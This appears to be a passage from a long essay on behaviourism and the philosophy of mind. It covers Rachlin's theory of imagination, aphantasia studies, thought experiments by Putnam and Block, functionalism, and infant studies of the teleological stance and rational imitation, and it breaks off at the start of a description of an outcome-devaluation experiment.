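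A rat that responded only to the light it could see should have pressed equally in both tests. Blaisdell proposes that the visible light brings the other one to mind because the two had often come on together. The rat can see that the other light is off when its dark bulb is in view, but acts as if the light may be on when the bulb is hidden. He says the rat has an image, meaning an active representation of the sensory details of an absent event.

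A behaviourist has a simpler explanation. Whenever pressing had been rewarded, the rat could see an unlit bulb, so the sight of one had become part of the signal for pressing, and the cover removed that signal. The cover might also have been strange enough to put the rat off. Later work by Fast, Blaisdell and colleagues weakens both explanations but doesn't rule them out. In 2016 they found that the effect depended on what the rats had previously learned about the lights, which strangeness alone would not explain. It also depended on the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

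The rats must retain something from training about a light they can't see. An expectation of a certain strength would be enough, and their pressing doesn't show whether it contains sensory detail. The result still fits Rachlin's definition well, because when the rats can't see the second light, they behave somewhat as they would if they could see it shining.

### People who report no images

Some people say they have no mental images. Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015, and an ABAI post gives an estimate of up to 4 per cent of the population, which includes people with faint imagery. The post treats people with aphantasia as a problem for Skinner. If seeing things that are absent results from ordinary experience, everybody should do it, because nearly everybody has heard dinner bells followed by food and missed an absent friend. The post proposes a test of Skinner's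 account, not yet attempted, in which behaviour analysts would look for unusual histories in people with aphantasia and then try to teach them to form images.

Yet people without images often do well at tasks that seem to need them. In 2010 Zeman and colleagues described MX, a retired surveyor who had suddenly lost his imagery after a heart procedure. He could still describe landmarks from memory and solve rotation problems like Shepard and Metzler's, but his response times did not rise with the angle of rotation as they usually do. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson (2024) compared larger groups and found that people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation but more accurate. They also reported less picturing and more step-by-step analysis. Success at mental rotation therefore does not require a conscious image. Skinner's painted-cube problem had already suggested this, since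 one can solve it by reasoning that a cube has eight corners.

People with aphantasia probably differ from others in their imagery itself, not just in how they describe it, because the difference also appears in measurements that do not depend on description. In a 2022 study by Kay and colleagues, people with ordinary imagery looked at bright or dark shapes and then imagined them. Their pupils narrowed slightly when they imagined the bright ones. The pupils of 18 people with aphantasia responded normally to real shapes but did not respond to the brightness of imagined ones. Their pupils did widen when they were asked to imagine four shapes instead of one, which is a sign of effort, so they were evidently trying.

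People with aphantasia may still have an inner process of some kind. Shuai Chang, Pearson and colleagues reported in 2025 that when people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern, activity in their early visual cortex differed according to which pattern it was. This activity didn't resemble their activity during seeing, as it did in people with ordinary imagery. It might count as unconscious imagery on Nanay's definition, but it could also be a trace of thinking about the pattern in some other form.

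Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) had 22 people with aphantasia, who lack mental imagery, and 24 people with imagery read frightening stories in a dark room. The stories appeared a phrase at a time, and one described a shark near a swimmer. The researchers measured how well each person's skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating. During the stories, it climbed steadily in the people with imagery and hardly changed in those with aphantasia. It rose in both groups when they looked at frightening photographs, so the people with aphantasia were capable of alarm.

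The ability to form images evidently helps a story about danger produce some of the body's reactions to real danger. So by Rachlin's definition, the readers with imagery were imagining the shark better than the others, probably because of the private picturing that he had set aside as mechanism. But sweating is only one of the things people do near a shark, and the actor who ran from the lion while thinking about his supper did the rest without picturing the danger.

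## Whether behaviour leaves out inner processes and experience

An actor who pictures a lion every night and an actor who thinks about his supper can give the same performance, but they will probably describe it differently afterwards. Rachlin can therefore say that a longer record would tell them apart. His critics have looked for cases in which no record would, however long. Their argument has two premises:

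1. Two beings could behave alike all their lives and still differ in mind.
2. If states of mind were patterns of overt behaviour, two beings who behaved alike all their lives would have the same states of mind.

If both premises are true, states of mind are not patterns of overt behaviour. The second only spells out Rachlin's theory, so he has to reject the first.

How much the argument proves depends on the word "could". One imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition, but not a scientific hypothesis, since we can imagine planets that don't move as Newton's laws predict. Rachlin often seems to be offering a definition, but in his 2012 reply to critics he also described his viewpoint as pragmatic, and held that something is true if it is useful in the long run to behave as if it were. A pragmatist can admit that a strange case is possible and ask what anyone would gain by allowing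 for it.

### People who never show pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) attacked logical behaviourism, the view that everything we say about minds could be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. Its supporters took as their model the work of Whitehead and Russell, who had identified the number two with the set of all pairs, three with the set of all trios, and so on. This let them do arithmetic without assuming that numbers were objects in addition to sets. Putnam remarked that nobody had carried out the translation for minds in even one way, whereas the mathematicians had completed theirs for numbers.

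He thought that "pain" worked more like the name of a disease. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors concluded that some patients with every symptom of polio, but without the virus, had never had polio. Even before the discovery, a doctor could suspect without contradiction that a patient with all the symptoms didn't have polio. "Polio" must therefore already have meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Similarly, we explain the word "pain" by pointing to winces and groans, but pain normally causes these and doesn't consist of them.

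Putnam imagined a community of "super-Spartans" to show that pain can occur without its usual signs. They have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, so they don't wince, sweat or clench their fists. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and may admit to it in a pleasant voice, but they have strong principles against showing it. A behaviourist might object that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language and sharing their parents' principles. One adult then gives up these principles and begins to groan, but reports that his pains are no worse than before. If a behaviourist accepts this man as proof that his whole species can feel pain, then nobody could properly have said so if he had never lived.

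Calm reports of pain are still overt behaviour, so Putnam also imagines "super-super-Spartans", who deny having pains and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nothing he ever does shows it.

Rachlin's long patterns of behaviour deal quite well with Putnam's first community, because pain makes people avoid injury as well as groan. People born unable to feel it burn their hands, bite their tongues and walk on broken bones. Members of the first community, who feel pain in silence, would injure themselves less often than people who felt nothing, and a few years' record of injuries would show the difference. To make his second community behave exactly like people without pain, Putnam has to suppose either that its members let themselves burn or that people without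 pain have learned to avoid injury just as well by looking. Both are imaginable, which is enough for his argument against defining pain as behaviour. But such cases hardly weaken Rachlin's practical advice to judge by long stretches of behaviour.

A logical behaviourist might object that nobody could test whether the silent people were in pain. Putnam answers that overt behaviour is not the only possible evidence. He imagines that scientists detect a new kind of wave from human brains and find a simple code that turns it into English sentences matching what the person is thinking. If the same code turned the waves from the silent people's brains into complaints about pain, nobody could attribute this to chance. Similarly, we know from lines in the sun's light that it contains cadmium, though nobody has heated cadmium there. Putnam would doubt the result if scientists found a second kind of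 wave that decoded into gloating over how the first had fooled the Earthlings. Rachlin wants psychologists to use terms that observers can check, and any observer with the right instrument could check these waves, although they are not behaviour.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The super-Spartans are meant to show that someone can be in a mental state without the usual behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked the converse question about intelligence, by which he meant the ability to think or reason at all: could something behave intelligently without being intelligent? Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend to think without ever giving itself away unless it could think.

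In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. (In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges picked one version of GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.) Block thought judges were too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. So Block considered a stricter standard that defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

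He then designed a machine to meet it. Programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that starts with all three sentences and types the fourth. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

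The list of conversations would be far too long to store. Block considers an objector who arbitrarily supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, whereas the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could store only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's 50 sentences varied, but this would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but less well against a pragmatist, who will never meet such a machine.

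Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid this explosion of possibilities. Block pointed out that accepting this amendment means conceding his main point, because the new condition is about how the system produces its replies, not what the replies are.

Block also describes a case that could really happen, in which a man plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. A behaviourist can reply that the man's behaviour would also reveal the trick, since he would be lost against a single opponent. But the machine has no such weakness during its hour, and Block argues that programmers could in principle make the list long enough for any lifetime and extend it from typed sentences to everything a robot might sense and do.

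He claims only that some ways of producing intelligent-looking behaviour don't count as intelligence. He accepts that a mind could work differently from ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films but processed information very differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

One thing Block's machine lacks is a state that works like a belief. When a driver hears that the bridge is closed, she changes several plans at once, and changes them all back if she learns the news was false. If someone told the machine about the bridge, it too would go on to say sensible things about the tunnel and about being late for work. But each of these replies is stored separately in its list, and altering one would leave the others unchanged. The machine keeps track of how far the conversation has gone, but it has no state that guides all the replies that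 depend on the bridge, as the driver's belief guides her plans. In Neal Miller's terms, it has only direct links, with no state in the middle. An engineer could discover this difference in inner processing, even though the judge could not.

### Rachlin's twins, footballers and robot

In his essay about imagining a lion, Rachlin uses thought experiments of his own to show that his view is less odd than it sounds. In one, Jill has normal colour vision, but her twin brother Jack was born with his connections crossed, so that green light activates the brain mechanism that red light activates in other people, and vice versa. Jack learns to call tomatoes red, thinks of red as a warm colour because of fire, and stops at red lights. Neither he nor anyone else will ever notice a difference. Rachlin concludes that what counts for Jack is the relation between his behaviour and his surroundings.

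Something like this may actually happen. In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin drew attention to a genetic model of colour blindness which implied that about 14 men in 10,000 have the pigments of their red-sensitive and green-sensitive cells swapped. Some philosophers doubt that such a swap could go entirely unnoticed, because the relations among colours are not symmetrical. Most people see pale red as a distinct colour, pink, but see pale green as a shade of green, so Jack might wonder why pink has its own name. But if the swap really makes no difference to behaviour, Rachlin has to say that it makes no difference to what Jack sees. Many people feel sure that grass looks to Jack the way tomatoes look to Jill, which assumes that an experience depends on which mechanism is active rather than on what that mechanism has done for Jack since he was born.

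In the second case, American football teams of the distant future protect their players' brains from concussion by keeping them in the locker room, in wireless contact with the bodies. A player breaks a leg and writhes on the ground. Rachlin says the pain is in the player's behaviour, because the player on the field needs help and the brain in the locker room contains only the mechanism.

The answer is less convincing if the wireless link fails in one direction, so that signals from the leg still reach the brain but no commands come back and the body lies still. Something similar occasionally happens in surgery. Many patients receive one drug to make them unconscious and another to paralyse their muscles, and sometimes the first drug fails. A national audit in Britain and Ireland, published in 2014, found about one report of awareness for every 19,000 general anaesthetics, and some of these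 patients described pain. Rachlin could say that the pain consisted partly of what they did later, such as complaining, having nightmares or avoiding hospitals. But then whether a patient was in pain during surgery would depend on whether she lived long enough afterwards to do such things. It seems much better to say that the later behaviour is evidence of what she felt during surgery.

The third case is about someone who learns, after 50 happy years of marriage, that their dying spouse is a robot. Rachlin writes that he would not be disappointed. He says that if his wife had always behaved like a normal human being, she must "by definition" have had a normal human being's consciousness, and anything missing from her would have been irrelevant to him. He adds that the idea of an undetectable inner defect lets people look down on others who behave as well as they do, and that it can underlie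 racism.

This is a good warning about evidence. Fifty years of someone's affection, worry and jokes are better grounds for thinking they have a mind than most of us have for thinking our neighbours do. But the moral argument doesn't depend on Rachlin's definition. Racists who denied that their victims had feelings like their own were wrong about what those people felt, not just about how to use a word.

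The husband would probably also want to know how the robot worked. If it was a version of Block's machine, strangers had written every tender remark before the wedding. He would have much less reason to be disappointed if his wife had learned to love him from their life together, through inner states that functioned as beliefs and feelings, whatever they were made of.

### Giving Watson a human life

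IBM's computer Watson beat two champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. In an essay about it, Rachlin asked what else Watson would need to be human. He took being human to consist in acting as people do and playing a human part in society. An improved "Watson II" would therefore need long patterns of behaviour such as moderation, cooperation and morality, and language that reflects how these patterns fit together. He also proposed a tougher Turing test covering sensation, perception, imagination, thought, and emotions such as love, anger, hope and fear. Watson II's mechanism might or might not resemble a human nervous system.

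*The Behavior Analyst* published the essay in 2012 with four commentaries. In *Minding Rachlin's Eliminative Materialism*, McDowell (2012) argued that a machine would need first-person conscious experience, as well as complicated patterns of behaviour, before we could judge it human. He thought Rachlin had removed such experience to keep psychology materialist, and that this was unnecessary because philosophies of mind that give the brain a central place can keep both experience and materialism.

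Rachlin answered that he too believed consciousness was real, and would exclude only introspection as a scientific method. He wrote that introspection had been tried for at least a century and had produced little of value. That is too harsh, because introspective reports are useful if researchers can check them against other evidence. In the experiments on mental imagery, people's reports of how vividly they imagined something correlated with how likely they were to call it real, and reports of having no images were associated with differences in sweating and in the pupils.

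McDowell and Rachlin also disagreed over where consciousness is. McDowell quoted the philosopher John Searle, who compares conscious experience to the solidity of a piston and brain activity to the piston's molecular structure, making them one thing described at two levels. Rachlin said he would completely agree if Searle replaced brain activity with overt behaviour. Descartes had a reason to look for the mind in the brain, because he thought the soul was there, but Searle doesn't believe in such a soul.

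Brain stimulation now gives a better reason than Descartes's for thinking that experience depends on inner processes. Surgeons can make patients see flashes of light by stimulating the back of the brain, although nothing in the room has changed and the patients have done nothing. Rachlin would say that this locates only the mechanism of seeing. But we learn that a piston's solidity depends on its molecules by heating it until it softens, and stimulating the brain gives the same kind of evidence about seeing.

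Rachlin also replied to an objection from Searle, which McDowell had quoted, by arguing that Searle was treating what he could not imagine or understand as false. He added that many apparently obvious facts, especially those that put human beings at the centre of the universe, have proved less useful than their opposites. Elsewhere he compares our talk of inner consciousness to our talk of the sun's rising. The comparison is weakest for pain. Astronomers could explain why the sun only seems to go round the earth, but as Putnam points out, nobody can hallucinate pain, because anyone who can't tell their state from being in pain is in pain.

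### Something private to describe

In *What Would It Be Like to Be IBM's Computer, Watson?*, Schlinger (2012), another behaviourist, agreed with Rachlin that consciousness is in behaviour and not in the mechanism. But he counted silent speech as behaviour, and objected that Watson "would have no private world to experience and, thus, to describe". On his account, other people teach us to answer questions such as "What are you doing?" and "How are you feeling?", so we constantly describe our own behaviour and private events, often to ourselves. Watson II could not do this without senses directed at the inside of its own body.

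That requirement is much easier to meet than McDowell's. An engineer could give Watson II sensors for heat and strain in its own parts and train it to report when a joint was stiff. It could then describe something an onlooker could not see, but McDowell could still ask whether the stiffness felt like anything.

Rachlin begins his reply to Schlinger by arguing that people ask how we feel because our future behaviour affects them, and that we answer because theirs affects us. A man who says he is angry is predicting what he will do from what he has done before, and his wife may correctly tell him he isn't angry. If she asks what he thought of the couple they met at dinner and he calls them "a pair of creeps", he is talking about the couple. It would be absurd to suppose he meant words he had muttered to himself between her question and his answer.

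Rachlin is right about opinions like this one, but not about toothache. When a dentist taps one tooth after another and asks which hurts, she wants to find a damaged tooth or an inflamed nerve, and the patient's answer helps her because something in the tooth affects what he says. Rachlin asks why anyone except a neurologist should be interested in the state of our nervous systems, but a dentist has good reason to be.

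He then presents Schlinger with a dilemma. Schlinger says that covert behaviour gives rise to consciousness, with the help of nerves that sense movements inside the body. If being conscious of silent speech is just the activity of those nerves, then consciousness is in the mechanism, which Schlinger denies. If it also requires an inner perception of that activity, that perception must itself be perceived, and so on until only a soul is left to do the perceiving. This is a real difficulty for Schlinger but not for a functionalist, who can accept the first alternative and follow Dennett in dividing perception among simpler processes.

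The robotics researcher William Hutchison, in his commentary, identified thinking with talking to oneself. Rachlin answered that silent speech is neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking, and belongs to the mechanism that sometimes organises overt behaviour. He seems right that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a driver can work out how to get into a tight parking space without words, and a jingle can run through someone's head all day without their thinking about anything. But silent speech could still be part of thinking when someone uses it to work something out. Writing is also neither necessary nor sufficient for arithmetic, since people can add without a pencil and a child can copy out a sum without understanding it. Yet when an accountant adds up a column on paper, her writing is part of her adding.

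Rachlin also thought there was "insufficient room" between our nerves and our overt behaviour for covert behaviour to be what all our mental words refer to. He is surely right that they can't all refer to it, since a father's love for his daughter doesn't consist of sentences he mutters to himself. But someone can agree with him about love and still think that silent arithmetic is behaviour.

### What robots and heartbeats can tell us

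Hutchison mainly discussed what robotics and behaviour analysis can offer each other. Rachlin thought that robotics needed behaviour analysis more, because the builder of a humanlike robot must know what behaviour analysts know about people, while behaviour analysts can do their work without knowing how to build a robot. He compared the builder to a chair maker, who has to know what it is like to use a chair, though anybody can sit in one without knowing how to work a lathe. He advised builders to give robots the capacity to develop long patterns of behaviour, with whole patterns surviving or dying out over a robot's lifetime.

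The comparison with chairs is fair as long as everything works. But a psychologist whose patient becomes reckless after a stroke needs to know something about the brain. Rachlin's division of labour resembles Dennett's advice to predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, which also fails when the clock is broken.

Wojcik and Chemero wrote the last commentary. They work in radical embodied cognitive science, which studies thinking as an interaction between an organism and its surroundings instead of as the processing of inner representations. In one of their studies, participants controlled a cursor with a mouse while counting backwards, and the researchers measured their heart rate, breathing and sweating. Rachlin admired the work but denied that such measurements bring anyone closer to what the participants were conscious of. He would rather have seen a study of how participants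 divided their efforts between the two tasks as the rewards for each changed.

Both kinds of study could be useful. How a player divides her effort between the two tasks shows what she is attending to, and the reward for counting may well affect this. But two players could divide their effort in the same way while one is calm and the other is panicking. Measuring their heartbeats would probably distinguish them, but it couldn't show someone who had never panicked what panic feels like.

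Rachlin found more support in the philosopher Alva Noë, who says that consciousness is something we do, like dancing, rather than something that happens inside us, like digestion. But Noë also thinks that consciousness depends on the brain as well as on our history and surroundings, and Rachlin objected that this mixes two levels of explanation. The objection seems unnecessary, because an injury to the cerebellum can explain why somebody dances badly even though dancing is something that a whole person does.

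### Behaviourists on private events

A year before the exchange about Watson, *The Behavior Analyst* published a dispute over whether a science of behaviour needs private events. William Baum, who opened the dispute, thought them irrelevant. In his view, behaviour is an organism's interaction with its environment over time, and people are tempted to add private events when they look at too short a stretch of it. For example, when a chess player sits motionless for a minute, some inner activity seems necessary to fill the time. On Baum's approach, she is playing chess throughout the game, including the minute she sits still.

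David Palmer replied that a comprehensive science of behaviour has to consider private events. Charles Catania and Jack Marr also defended private events, Catania in a reply called "On Baum's Public Claim That He Has No Significant Private Events". Rachlin sided with Baum.

Baum's approach leaves out what happens in the chess player while she sits still. Two players with similar records might reach the same position and sit still for a minute. One works out what would follow from an attack on the left, and the other from an attack on the right. When the attack comes on the left, the first replies at once and the second needs another minute. Their earlier games might explain this difference, but if both had prepared equally for both attacks, we could not tell from their past which one each player considered this time. The difference came from something that happened during the first minute,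 when their surroundings and overt behaviour were the same.

In "Contingency Horizon" (2014), Sam Leigland defended private events against both Baum and Rachlin. His title refers to Skinner's account of how people can learn words for what only they can observe. For example, a parent who sees a swing hit a child in the mouth can teach the child a word for what the child feels. Leigland collected evidence from behaviour analysis and experimental psychology that private events can affect overt behaviour, and proposed studying the two together over short and long periods. This seems the best course because what a player does in a minute and what she does in a career can both matter, and Baum's term "multiscale" almost implies it.

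All the behaviourists in this dispute regarded private events as physical. Skinner, for example, said his toothache was as physical as his typewriter. The behaviourists disagreed about inner processing, so better recording instruments could help settle the question, as they did with thumb twitches too slight to see. But a recording of silent speech would not satisfy McDowell, who wanted to know whether Watson II would experience anything.

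### What a causal role leaves out

In a note to his paper, Putnam sketched an alternative to behaviourism that would define states such as pain by their place in a system's functional organisation, without mentioning overt behaviour or what the system is made of. This is the philosophers' sense of "functional", in which a state's function is its causal role. The same state of pain can then make one person groan and another, who would be ashamed to groan, smile politely. This description distinguishes the silent sufferers from people who feel no pain, because only the sufferers have an inner state that injury produces and that they struggle to hide. It also distinguishes Block's machine from Aunt Bertha.

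In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argued that functionalism inherits the troubles of behaviourism. In his best-known example, a large number of people control a robot, each doing one small job, so that together they reproduce the causal relations among somebody's mental states. If the robot broke its leg, they would pass on the signals that make it cry out, ask for a doctor and take more care on the stairs. The robot would fit the functional description, but many people doubt that it would be in pain.

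The philosopher William Lycan replied that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would find it just as hard to believe that the molecules around you had anything to do with experience. Block granted that this changes people's intuitions, but thought he could avoid the problem by having one person do all the work. If our confidence about the robot depends so much on where we imagine standing, it isn't strong evidence for either side.

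The case of the twins Jack and Jill raises the question about experience without involving any little people. Red light activates different mechanisms in the twins, but each mechanism makes its owner stop at traffic lights, think of fire and say "red". A description of causal roles therefore assigns the twins the same states, as Rachlin's theory does, and anyone who believes that grass looks different to Jack than to Jill must reject both. The twins could not find out whether it does by describing what they see, because both would say that grass is green.

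## The teleological stance, and tests that separate habits, goals and beliefs

Experiments on behaviour can show whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit, and whether an ape expects a man to search where an object is or where he thinks it is. The method is to find a case in which two descriptions that usually agree lead to different predictions. Some questions about minds can't be answered this way. For example, no experiment on behaviour could tell us whether grass looks the same to Jack as it does to Jill.

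Most people would accept either of two answers to the question "Why did the chicken cross the road?" "To get to the other side" gives the purpose of the crossing, while "it wanted to be on the other side" describes the chicken's mental state. Csibra and Gergely (1998) argue in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that these are different kinds of explanation, and that babies can use the first kind before the second.

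### An action, an end and an obstacle

Someone who gives the first answer is taking what Csibra and Gergely call the teleological stance. The observer relates what the agent does, the outcome it leads to, and the physical conditions that limit what anyone could do there. The outcome explains the action if and only if the action is the most efficient way of reaching it under those conditions. Csibra and Gergely call this the principle of rational action. The action, outcome and conditions all belong to the world as the observer sees it, so the observer need not suppose that the agent sees or wants anything.

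Suppose a woman regularly walks round a pond to a bench. An observer who knows any two of her goal, her path and the obstacles in her way can often work out the third. If the council drains the pond and grasses it over, an observer who knows that she is heading for the bench can predict that she will walk straight across. If a hedge hides the bench, her route round the pond suggests that there is something to reach on the far side. If fog hides the pond, the curve in her path suggests that something is in the way. Predicting her path is the safest of these inferences. The other two usually leave several possibilities open, because she could be going to a litter bin beside the bench or curving round a sleeping dog.

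Now suppose she has been away for a month, does not know the pond is gone, and walks to the bench in the dark. She goes around where the water used to be. On the teleological stance her detour makes no sense, because nothing is in the way. The observer can still treat her as acting efficiently by supposing that she thinks the pond is there. Csibra and Gergely describe this as adding states of affairs that may be unreal and that exist inside the agent before she acts. Treated this way, a goal becomes a desire and a physical constraint becomes a belief.

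They compare the change to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of any number but can be ignored in ordinary sums. We can likewise ignore people's beliefs when those beliefs are true. Crediting people with beliefs also gives us a new way to influence one another. Someone who takes only the teleological stance could change the woman's route by parking a van across it, while someone who credits her with beliefs can simply tell her that the pond has gone.

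In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra add that the same principle of rational action applies whether or not an observer attributes beliefs and desires to an agent. Dennett's intentional stance also rests on that principle. When an agent knows all the relevant facts, the teleological and intentional stances predict the same behaviour, so most everyday behaviour can't show which stance an observer is using. Csibra and Gergely admitted that the infants in their experiments might have been ascribing desires. They proposed a test with autistic children, many of whom have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. If "in order to" were short for "because she wanted to", these children should also have difficulty understanding other people's goals.

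### A circle that jumps over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), used habituation, a method in which experimenters show infants the same event until they lose interest, then change something and time how long the infants look. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect. In the first film, as Gergely describes it in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* (2003), a small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In one new film the small circle jumped as before, now over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

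The jump was familiar and the straight path was new, so infants who had noticed only the movements should have looked longer at the straight path. Instead, the infants looked significantly longer at the jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest. A control group had first seen the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked equally long at both films, so the first group's longer looking cannot be explained by a jump over nothing being interesting in itself. The infants' expectations depended on whether the jump had ever been needed.

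Later films tested the other two inferences. In one, a large ball followed a small ball until the small one went through a gap too narrow for the large one, which went around. A screen hid what happened next. When the experimenters revealed the hidden area, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small one, which had stopped, than if it turned and caught the small one. In another film, a circle jumped behind a screen that might have been hiding an obstacle. When the experimenters lifted the screen, the infants looked longer if there was no obstacle.

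In all these films, the efficient path is also the shortest one, and the psychologist Paul Harris suggested to Gergely that infants might just expect things to take the shortest path. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues tested this with an experiment in which the shortest path was no longer the most efficient. A rectangle moved like a worm through a gap in a wall to reach a circle, and when the gap was narrow it had to squeeze. Then a second gap appeared in the wall, wide but further away. Infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the near gap than when it took the easy detour. If they had expected it to take the shortest path, they would have looked longer at the detour. The same is true if they had expected it to keep doing what it had done before, because it had always gone straight through.

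David and Ann Premack criticised the 1995 experiment and proposed that infants had merely seen the change of movement as appropriate. Gergely and Csibra, in *A reply to Premack and Premack* (1997), answered that this was a less exact version of their own theory. They seem to be right, since "appropriate" must mean appropriate for reaching the large circle past whatever is in the way. A behaviourist could object that the infants had already spent a year watching people walk round furniture. They may have learned to expect efficient movement that way, but they applied the expectation to circles on a screen, and the objection is not a different account of what they expected.

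These results favour describing the infants as tracking goals and obstacles. The infants could produce them without thinking that the circle wants anything. The title of the 1995 paper credits the infants with Dennett's intentional stance, but three years later two of the same researchers explained the same looking times without referring to mental states.

### Lighting a lamp with one's head

If infants judge how efficient actions are, this might also affect what they copy. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff reported an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király guessed that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free, and took her not using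 them as a sign that using the head had some advantage.

They repeated the experiment with a woman who pretended to be cold and asked for a blanket. In one condition she held it closed with both hands, and in the other she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands free on the table. A week later, 9 of 13 infants (69 per cent) copied the head touch if her hands had been free, and 3 of 14 (21 per cent) did if her hands had been occupied. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier report of the experiment, gives the figures as 75 and 27 per cent, but its statistical test fits 69 and 21. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the woman whose hands were occupied, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so they had not forgotten what she did.

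The result rests on very few infants. If two in each group had done the opposite, the counts would have been 7 of 13 and 5 of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The result also fits the theory less well than the percentages suggest. Every infant in both groups touched the lamp with a hand, and most of those who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so they can't have chosen the head touch as the best way to turn on the light. The 2001 report suggests that they wanted to discover what was good about the head touch, or to remind the woman of her funny action, which has nothing to do with efficiency.

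Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Harold Bekkering, who had helped to run the original experiment, offered a simpler explanation in 2011. They argued that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches their own, and infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, attributed the result to distraction. Infants who stare at the unusual sight of a woman wrapped up to the neck in a blanket may take in less of what she does with her head.

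Both groups repeated the original conditions and again found more copying when the woman's hands were free. In Beisert and colleagues' study, 10 of 14 infants copied her when her hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when they were not. All three explanations predict this difference, so the evidence that can distinguish them comes from the new conditions each group added.

| What the infants saw | Prediction from efficiency | Prediction from posture | Prediction from distraction | Result |
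|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the table, a ball in each | Less copying | More | More | More |
| Blanket fastened by a button, hands free beneath it | More | Less | Less | Less |
| Free hands held up in the air | More | Less | Less | Less |
| Blanket held closed, but worn through five minutes of play beforehand | Less | Less | More | More (11 of 15) |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | More | More | Less | In between (8 of 15) |

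Paulus and colleagues tested the first three conditions and Beisert and colleagues the last two. Distraction explains the results best, although the result with the smiley faces did not differ significantly from either original condition. Beisert and colleagues did not rule out judgements of efficiency, as they claim to have done. During those five minutes, the woman kicked a ball and played without using her hands, so the infants may have decided that the game was to do things without hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, point out that the findings of Paulus's group also have other explanations, since the woman with the balls, for instance, could have put one down.

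Not every later study has found the original difference. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 infants in two studies. Half of them copied the head touch in one study and 42 per cent in the other, compared with 2 of 41 infants who had not seen it. Whether the adult's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference. But the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the infants had less reason to think her hands were busy, and in the first study only ten infants saw her hands.

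Király, Csibra and Gergely have since replicated the original pattern, but it was much weaker when the adult neither looked at the infant nor spoke. According to Heimann and colleagues, the three now explain the pattern partly by infants' readiness to learn from someone who seems to be teaching them. The lamp experiment is therefore poor evidence for the teleological stance. The circles experiment is better evidence because an infant's looking does not depend on whether it wants to join in.

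### Acts that look inefficient

Another weakness of the theory is that it explains seemingly inefficient actions differently in different experiments. The infants who saw a circle jump when nothing blocked its way supposedly gave up on finding a goal and formed no expectation. In the lamp experiment, infants supposedly assumed that an odd action had a hidden advantage. In the squeezing experiment, a control group saw a wall with part of it missing, so the rectangle never had to squeeze. These infants still came to expect it to squeeze, and Gergely suggests that they either thought it liked squeezing or short routes, or assumed it had some reason they had missed.

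*Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* (Schachner and Carey, 2013) adds the further possibility that observers take the movements themselves to be the goal, as we surely do when we watch a dance or a ritual. Each of these reactions is reasonable, but a theory that allows all of them can explain almost any result unless it specifies beforehand which to expect. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner's notion of a stimulus.

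### Spoiling the reward

A circle in a film has no goals, however well the teleological stance predicts where it will go. To find out whether an animal acts for the sake of a goal, an experimenter can change how much the goal is worth to it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an influential experiment of this kind in 1981. The method is called outcome devaluation, and it means making a reward unattractive after training, to see whether the animal stops working for it. The experiment had three stages:

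1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind, which came regardless of what they did.
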